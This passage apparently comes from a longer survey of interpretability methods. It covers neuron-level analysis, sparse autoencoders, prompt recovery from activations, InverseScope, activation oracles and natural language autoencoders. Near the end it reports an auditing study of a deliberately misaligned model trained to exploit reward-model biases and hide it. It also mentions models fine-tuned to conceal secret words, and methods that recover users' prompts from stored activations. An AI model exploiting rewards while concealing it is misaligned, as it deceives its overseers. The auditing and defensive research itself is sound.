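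A neuron's input weights can add detail to a label based on its strongest examples. One neuron in the model by Gao and colleagues responds mostly to numbers, so its strongest examples would suggest a simple number detector. However, the descriptions of its nine non-zero input weights included separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### An untested advantage for visualisation

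The evidence on these sparse models comes mainly from ablation and natural examples. Gao and colleagues interpreted neurons using their activations on task examples and activation patching, and wrote the misleading bracket prompts by hand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used ablation on existing text. Neither group optimised an input to excite a neuron or recovered inputs from an activation. The letter-counting and addition transformers used to test InversionView had ordinary dense weights.

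These studies therefore leave open whether sparse weights make visualisation or inversion more reliable. There is some reason to expect that they do, because removing the weight on x2 would turn the cat-and-car neuron into ReLU(x1), whose optimised input correctly shows a cat. But the search would leave x2 at its starting value, so a car could still appear in the picture. Weight-sparse models would be good for measuring any benefit, because researchers could check a neuron's visualisation against its few connections.

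### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the dense network as it is and looks for a sparse description of its activations. From an activation z, it computes a list of feature strengths f and uses them to rebuild the activation from learned directions d1, d2 and so on:

f = ReLU(Wz + c)

ẑ = b + f1d1 + f2d2 + …

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

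The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so most of the strengths are zero for any one input. An SAE usually has many more directions than there are neurons. In the earlier example, a successful SAE would learn the directions A, B and C and represent (−0.5, 0.87) as B alone, even though the first number by itself cannot distinguish B from C.

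Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presented this approach for language models in 2023. Its main weakness is that it doesn't describe whatever the reconstruction leaves out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when one layer's activations are replaced with a leading SAE's reconstruction. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have changed since then, but a small average error in the activations can still accompany a large loss of ability.

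SAEs and several other methods can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Before attributing a result to training, researchers need to compare it with one from an untrained copy of the network, as with reconstructions from a layer.

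SAE features have nevertheless improved some visualisations, such as those of a vision transformer and of Stable Diffusion. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) visualised an SAE feature and then tested what it does. Flovik trained the SAE on the last layer before the output of ResNet-18, an image classifier adjusted for a small set of ImageNet classes. Activation maximisation on one feature turned noise into vague circles and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This matches the photographs that activate the feature, but it is an easy case, because a feature so close to the output can correspond almost exactly to a class.

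The tests then changed the classifier's final weights in proportion to a feature's contribution. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. Another feature responded to towers and was active for churches and tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, presumably because stained glass and steeples were enough to identify them. An image of a tower would have correctly shown what activates this feature, but not which of the two classes depends on it.

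Directions found without an SAE can also be more useful than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The principal components did better in a user study and on two measures of how fully they accounted for the network's behaviour.

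### The case for returning to neurons

In 2023, Anthropic rated how interpretable the parts of a small one-layer language model were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. This helped persuade many researchers to study SAE features instead. Several groups argued in late 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October, Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition in GoogLeNet, the network used in many of the visualisation experiments. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features. Cammarata trained improved versions of GoogLeNet across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader but still related concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer had seemed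 interpretable, but 99% to 100% were interpretable after changes to the architecture, with the same network size and training data.

A neuron that looks polysemantic may also have started with one concept and expanded to related ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think them unrelated. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. But this figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job.

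### What excites a neuron and what it contributes

An MLP neuron affects the rest of a transformer by adding a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Activation maximisation and corpus search show only what makes the neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the fixed vectors as well.

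Their first example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. If x1 stands for the tool and x2 for the Gospel, this is the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) from the start of the section, except that here the shared output, "John", is an obvious reason for one neuron to respond to both.

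A search for the highest positive activation would miss how this neuron adds "John". Neurons in this model multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, so their activations can be negative. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, and the neuron adds "John" by subtracting its fixed vector.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. After moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they also concluded that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is somewhat surprising, since Belrose and colleagues had found that the residual stream's patterns of variation change between distant layers. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

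These results partly depend on the J-lens, which can miss concepts with no single-token name and uses one average matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report a newer version that groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It finds intermediate concepts more reliably, but Shone and Dunlap's experiments used the original kind.

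In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether the readings are useful. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

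### Strong activations and the number of neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much a language model relies on its strongest activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

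One problem with feature visualisation is that, in tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people who had learned what excites a unit most could barely predict its response to slightly weaker examples. This failure would matter less if weaker activations hardly affected the output, but the examples came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If image units behave similarly, the examples people failed on were in the range that most affects the output.

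Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text that strongly excites the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions a specific subject such as Colorado. In a harder test, the model estimated the neuron's activation at every token. Using these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that excited neurons more than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

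Later in November, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which questioned how far the sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

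The 7.8% figure for the Qwen model left out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, and still needed 12% under a more efficient one. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together.

The two sides partly measure different things. Tigges and colleagues show that one can describe and test individual neurons in a large model, whereas inneratom-ai counts how many descriptions a full account of one prediction might need. The quotation-mark circuit required only 12 nodes, but it performs a single simple task in a model trained to have few connections. An account of everything Gemma 3's largest model does at one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a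 clear description. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

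## Recovering prompts from the activations of large language models

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer language model almost certainly gives every prompt a different activation, so that the exact preimage of each activation is a single prompt. The theorem applies to models that process text from left to right, like GPT-2, and to the residual stream at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt.

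This is possible even though many inputs to the three-input network share an activation. That network's inputs vary continuously, whereas prompts of limited length form a finite set, which can fit into a small space without any overlap. Four of the 1,331 one-decimal inputs to the three-input network produce (0.4, 0.3), but only because its weights are round numbers. If x1 had a weight of 1.003 in h1 instead of 1, those four inputs would give four slightly different activations. ReLU would still map every input that leaves both units inactive to (0, 0), which is why the theorem excludes it.

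### Why prompts almost never collide

Suppose a language model has three letters, with values a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5. Its activation is a single number that starts at 0. At each letter, the model multiplies the activation by a weight w and adds the letter's value. The prompt "ab" gives w + 2 and "ba" gives 2w + 1, so they have the same activation only if w is 1. If w is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of that is zero. With w = 0.4, all twelve prompts of one or two letters have different activations.

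The proof extends this reasoning to a real transformer:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. If every component is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line in a plane.
2. Find one choice of weights that separates the prompts, which rules out zero everywhere. If the prompts differ at the last token, switch off everything except the embeddings. If they differ earlier, make an attention head copy information from the first mismatch.
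3. Draw the initial weights from a continuous distribution. The probability of landing on a set with no volume is zero, and this remains true for all pairs of prompts together because there are finitely many.
4. Train the model. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but almost nowhere can it flatten one. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

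The conditions are a finite vocabulary and prompt length, smooth activation functions such as GELU, random initial weights and step sizes below 1. Anyone can still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the argument does not cover common training practices such as clipping gradients and using low-precision numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a theoretical collision probability of zero does not show how far apart activations are in practice.

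Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and compared about 5 billion pairs. No two activations came within 0.000001 of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. In a harder test on GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma, this gave over 34 billion pairs per prompt, again with no collisions. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the claim that the others don't collide either depends on the theorem.

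Storing the models' weights with only 4 or 8 bits each didn't produce collisions either. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. In the hardest cases, changing a token also moved the activation less in longer prompts. Prompts can therefore have distinct activations that are difficult to tell apart.

### SIPIT: one token at a time

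Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It requires the model and one layer's activations at every token, not just the last token. The activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can identify the tokens in order, starting with the first.

In the three-letter model with w = 0.4, suppose the activations are 1 and 2.4. For the first position, SIPIT tries a, b and c, which give 1, 2 and 5, so the letter is a. It then keeps a and tries each letter after it, which gives 1.4, 2.4 and 5.4, so the second letter is b. The closest of these values are 1 apart, so SIPIT would still choose correctly if the recorded activation were wrong by less than 0.5.

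SIPIT needs at most T × V trials to recover a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses the gradient to choose which token to try next. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a continuous vector, adjusts that vector to bring the predicted activation closer to the recorded one, and tries the nearest token it has not yet ruled out.

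SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten of the prompts were random sequences. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama. It tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per token on average.

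In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reran SIPIT on GPT-2 and again recovered all 100 test prompts, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method finishes the continuous search before it tests any real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of prompts when it could test the 2,000 nearest tokens, and 97.5% with 10,000 tokens and twice as many search steps. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. A wrong token produces a mismatch at that position and all later ones, so the method can detect its failures without the original text.

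Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text. One obvious way to protect that text is to add noise to the activations. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise on single activations and found none that both kept the model's predictions reasonably accurate and gave reasonable protection against an attacker trying to pick the right prompt from a list.

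### Why outputs are harder to invert

The theorem implies that the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. If we had only the final 2.4 from the three-letter model, we could not confirm the a before looking for the b. We would have to consider whole prompts, whose number grows exponentially with length.

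Recovering a prompt from a model's output has the same difficulty. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents a search algorithm for this task called SODA. It represents each unknown token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts all the mixtures together by gradient descent. At every step, it forms a prompt from the highest-weighted token at each position and checks whether that prompt gives the right output. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from new random values.

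In tests on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, SODA used the model's logits for every possible next token to reconstruct random prompts of one to ten tokens. It recovered 79.5% of them exactly, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method. The rate fell steeply with length, from 100% at three tokens to 86.7% at seven and 13.6% at ten. For GPT-2 small, the rate at ten tokens was only 0.2%. Natural text was easier than random tokens, and SODA recovered 95.7% of prompts taken from the kind of stories TinyStories-33M was trained on.

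These failures probably come from the difficulty of the search rather than from missing information. A prompt with the right first token and wrong later ones may look no better than one that is wrong throughout. TinyStories-33M calculates its 50,257 logits from an activation of only 768 numbers, so the full set of logits is normally enough to work out that activation. Skapars and colleagues also never found a wrong prompt that matched the logits.

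Information is also missing when only the output text is available, because many prompts lead to the same text. Even with 25 tokens of output, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts. In a separate test on prompts of up to three tokens, it recovered 0.7% from a single output token, 91.8% from the 100 highest logits for that token and 99.9% from all the logits.

### Why exact recovery explains little

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, their theorem gives interpretability research a sound foundation, because missing information can't explain a probe's failure to find something in the last activation. But the theorem makes a successful recovery less informative. If every activation identifies its whole prompt, then a sufficiently powerful decoder can recover any property of the prompt from any layer, whether or not the model uses that property.

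Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that the language model BERT gives every sentence unique activations. Those activations then contain exactly as much information about, say, grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They suggested instead studying how easy the information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a way to measure this that accounts for how much data is available to train the probe.

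An activation can identify a passage even when the passage makes no difference to the model's choice of next word, as one of Nikolaou and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They took 10,000 different passages of 50 tokens and ended each with a request to complete the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. The next word was always "dog", but the last activations were all different.

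Interventions don't automatically solve this either. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests that match parts of a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, then swap those parts and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that any network can be matched to any algorithm if activations are unique, the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, and some other fairly weak assumptions hold. When the task was to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name, they got a perfect match for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These tests therefore need to restrict the matching, for example by requiring it to be linear.

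InversionView restricts an ε-preimage to prompts whose activations lie within a distance ε of the original prompt's activation. If ε were zero, every ε-preimage would contain only the original prompt, and every activation would seem to encode all of it. With a larger ε, the method shows which changes to the prompt barely move the activation. In the three-letter model, changing the first letter of "ab" to b moves the activation by 0.4, while changing the second letter to a moves it by 1. SIPIT recovers both letters equally well, even though the second is more prominent in the activation.

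A model may not use a piece of information even if it is prominent in the activations, so an interpretation based on distance also needs a test such as activation patching, with the activations and replacements chosen in advance.

### InverseScope

InverseScope, which Luo and colleagues developed in 2025, applies this idea to models of up to 7 billion parameters. Instead of using a strict cut-off, it can give every input a probability that falls with distance:

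P(x; z) ∝ k(D(f(x), z) / ε)

The symbols z, f(x), D and ε mean the same as for InversionView, and the function k sets how quickly the probability falls. One option is k(u) = exp(−u²). Setting k to 1 below the threshold and 0 above it gives InversionView's rule.

For the activation 2.4 in the three-letter model, with ε = 0.4 and only two-letter prompts allowed, the probabilities are:

| Prompt | Activation | Distance | exp(−(distance/ε)²) | Probability |
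|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 63.3% |
| bb | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 23.3% |
| ba | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 6.7% |
| ca | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 6.7% |
| aa | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

The other four prompts have almost no chance of appearing.

To measure how strongly the activations encode a feature, Luo and colleagues calculate how often the sampled inputs share it with the original. A feature here is any function g that assigns a label to an input, such as its last letter. The feature consistency rate is

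FCR(g) = average over x̂ of Pr[g(x) = g(x̂)], with x drawn from P(x; f(x̂))

where x̂ is an original input from the dataset. For the single original "ab", the samples end in b about 87% of the time and start with a about 63% of the time. Averaging such figures over all the original inputs gives the rate for each feature. It should be compared with chance, which is 33% here. If every prompt in the dataset ended in b, the rate for the last letter would be 100% even for an activation that encoded nothing.

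### Training the generator

A real task has too many possible inputs to list, so InverseScope trains a generator to sample them. Luo and colleagues first fine-tune GPT-2 small to write inputs for the task, such as sentences in which one person gives something to another. They then freeze it and train additional control layers, which calculate a vector from the activation and add it to the generator's residual stream. How strongly the layers add this vector depends on the text written so far, so the activation can affect some words more than others. Each place in the studied model has its own linear map, which lets one generator handle activations from all of them.

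They add random noise to each activation and train the generator to recover the original input from the result. They found that without noise, the generator tends to memorise which input belongs to which activation. The injectivity theorem suggests a reason, because if every activation belongs to one prompt, the ideal generator returns that prompt. With noise, an activation of 2.6 in the three-letter model could equally well have started as 2.4 from "ab" or 2.8 from "bb", so the generator has to learn to produce both. If the noise has the same shape as k, the ideal generator samples from P(x; z). InversionView adds noise only after training, when it generates samples.

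Luo and colleagues compared InversionView and InverseScope on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, using InversionView's threshold rule. On average, 10.2% of InversionView's samples fell outside the threshold and were rejected, compared with 3.5% of InverseScope's. In the worst case, the rates were 60.5% for InversionView and 31.7% for InverseScope. This is only a gain in efficiency, since a generator that always returned the original sentence would have no rejections.

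The samples that Luo and colleagues print for three heads are in fact varied. The original sentence has Mary giving John a drink. Counting the features that the printed samples share with it gives a rough idea of what each head encodes:

| Attention head | Giver is Mary | Recipient is John | Item is a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 9 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
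| Layer 9, head 3 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Over the full test set, the five heads with the highest consistency rates for the recipient were all heads that Wang and colleagues had already found to raise or lower that name's score. The head that encodes the item is harder to explain, because the item is irrelevant to choosing the name.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Luo and colleagues next used RAVEL, a dataset of prompts about the attributes of things such as cities. For example, the prompt "People in Paris usually speak" is about language. They tried to identify the attribute from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at the last token. To do this, they used InverseScope to generate a similar prompt and checked which attribute it was about. For comparison, they used two sets of SAEs, one trained on general text and one on RAVEL. In each set, they chose the feature that best indicated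 each attribute and checked whether it was active.

InverseScope was more accurate than both sets of SAEs in every layer, but the task suits it unusually well. Each attribute corresponds to certain prompt templates, and the generator had learned to write exactly those templates. The SAEs had to indicate each attribute with a single feature, even if the information was spread over several. RAVEL is also designed to test whether changing an activation changes the model's behaviour, and this comparison left that part out. The result therefore shows that InverseScope is good at recognising the kind of prompt behind an activation, but not that it explains activations better than SAEs do.

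### When a model separates the task from the word

The most informative application concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt gives several English words with their French translations and ends with "lead", the model answers "plomb". In 2023, Hendel and colleagues copied the last token's activation from such a prompt into a run on a prompt that contained only a new word, such as "black". At a few middle layers, this made the model answer "noir", so the activation had carried over the task of translating into French. At later layers, the model answered "plomb", the translation of "lead".

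Luo and colleagues wanted to know why this works only at certain layers. They trained InverseScope on prompts for six translation tasks, between English and French, Italian or Spanish in either direction. They then measured two consistency rates for the output of each attention layer at the last token, one for the translation task and one for the word to translate:

| Model | Output consistently encodes the task but not the word | Word begins to appear |
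|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Layers 13–15 | Around layer 16 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Layers 12–14 | After layer 15 |

In both models, the layers that encode the task without the word are the ones where copying the activation transfers the task. Luo and colleagues conclude that attention adds the task to the residual stream first and the word a few layers later. They think the task remains in the stream but the word masks it. The match between the two sets of layers in both models is good evidence for the order. The masking is less certain, because they did not test whether removing the word from a later activation would let the task transfer again.

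Exact recovery could not have revealed this order, because the theorem also holds for the residual stream at earlier layers. The last token's activation therefore identifies both the task and the word long before layer 13.

InverseScope has so far worked reliably only on inputs of a few tens of tokens, and a person still has to think of the features to test. Each generator learns from the inputs of a single task, so the method, like InversionView, can reveal only distinctions that occur among those inputs.

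## Training language models to describe activations in words

InverseScope generates inputs that share an activation, and a person must work out what those inputs have in common. Researchers have also trained language models to describe an activation directly. A description can express things that no single input spells out, such as that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker. But researchers can run a generated input through the network to check that it produces the activation, and they can't check a description this way. A language model can also write a plausible description without using the activation.

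### Questions with known answers

Patchscopes gets descriptions from a model that hasn't been trained to interpret a middle-layer activation inserted into its prompt. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model to do this. As Barez and colleagues describe it, an existing language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model (the one under study) some attribute, along with questions and answers about that attribute. For example, the prompt might be an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the target's tone. The researchers record the target's activations and train another model, the verbaliser, to answer the question from them. They know the right answer because the control prompt specifies the attribute.

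Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target. Its prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this sentiment positive?", where each question mark holds the place of one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method rescales each activation v to the length of the residual stream h at its placeholder and adds it:

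h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activation v is (0, 20). Rescaling v to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives (3, 9). Rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations.

The training set contains about a million examples of three kinds: LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text.

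One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle was often wrong, and nothing in its training taught it to express uncertainty.

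Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that LatentQA encourages guessing because the activations often don't contain the answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised their chance-adjusted benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310. The score reached 0.435 when they also used five neighbouring layers, trained the oracle to predict text that the target itself had written, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. The stronger insertion barely changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

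Asking repeatedly also helps. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten sampled answers gave the same word, that word was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced that much agreement.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn an activation into text and then turn the text back into an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

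- The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those passages. It consists of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a learned linear map that turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

Training tries to minimise the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

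FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but gradients can't pass back through the verbaliser's choice of words. The verbaliser therefore trains by reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error as its reward. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

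This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation, so the researchers rely on initial training with summaries to make this more likely. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text leading up to each activation, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next token. Training both parts of the NLA on these summaries gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting far from its initial way of writing. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

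NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

### Whether longer training gives better descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to find out whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. In each test, they could predict something the activation should encode. Performance improved over training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions improved but not that they contain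 information missing from the text.

The researchers also checked whether the two parts had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning. But the descriptions became less well written during training, and their rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

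Longer training can make some descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Every test they tracked improved sharply during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information contributes little to reconstruction, so training replaces it with details that contribute more.

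### Tracing answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the first plausible cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five transcripts they examined, each with an answer in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

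This led them to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples. The discovery is good evidence for the theme of the descriptions because it doesn't depend on the NLA. It doesn't confirm every detail, but the researchers didn't need those details to find the fault. With an activation oracle, they would have had to ask about the user's native language, which they hadn't thought to do.

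### An auditing test

For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that their colleagues had deliberately misaligned. The colleagues first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviours.

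Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent provoked one of the odd behaviours, and the NLA described it as a known reward-model bias.

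The researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, which an auditor might not be able to do with an unfamiliar model. NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. When agents could search the text from the model's initial training, they often found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit.

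### Knowledge that comes from the verbaliser

A verbaliser is a language model, so it can answer many questions without any information about the target's internal processing. The Patchscopes description of Princess Diana raised the same problem, because her birth and death years could have come from the layers after the patch.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) compared LatentQA and Patchscopes with giving the same language model the original prompt instead of any activations. The tests used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations of the two methods, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 64% with a LatentQA verbaliser, 38% with Patchscopes and 64% with the prompt alone. For Ministral 8B, accuracy was higher with the prompt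 alone than with either method. These tests therefore can't show that a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the prompt.

They then tried ordinary inversion, training a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations at all its tokens. They gave the reconstruction to an unmodified Llama model along with the question. This also averaged 64%, so the reconstructed prompt and general knowledge were enough to match the verbaliser. Inversion was less accurate with only one token's activation, but it still matched Patchscopes on half the tasks, even though Patchscopes again had one attempt per layer.

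A stricter test requires knowledge that only the target has. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of imaginary people, then asked verbalisers about six attributes, such as each person's country and favourite food. In one version, the attributes fitted the associations of the people's names. In another, they shuffled the attributes, and in a third, they invented both the people and the attributes. The averages for the LatentQA verbaliser on Llama were:

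| What the target had learned | What the verbaliser had learned | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | Nothing about these people | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing about these people | 4% |
| Invented people and attributes | Nothing about these people | 0% |
| Invented people and attributes | The same facts | 24% |
| Nothing about these people | Invented people and attributes | 27% |

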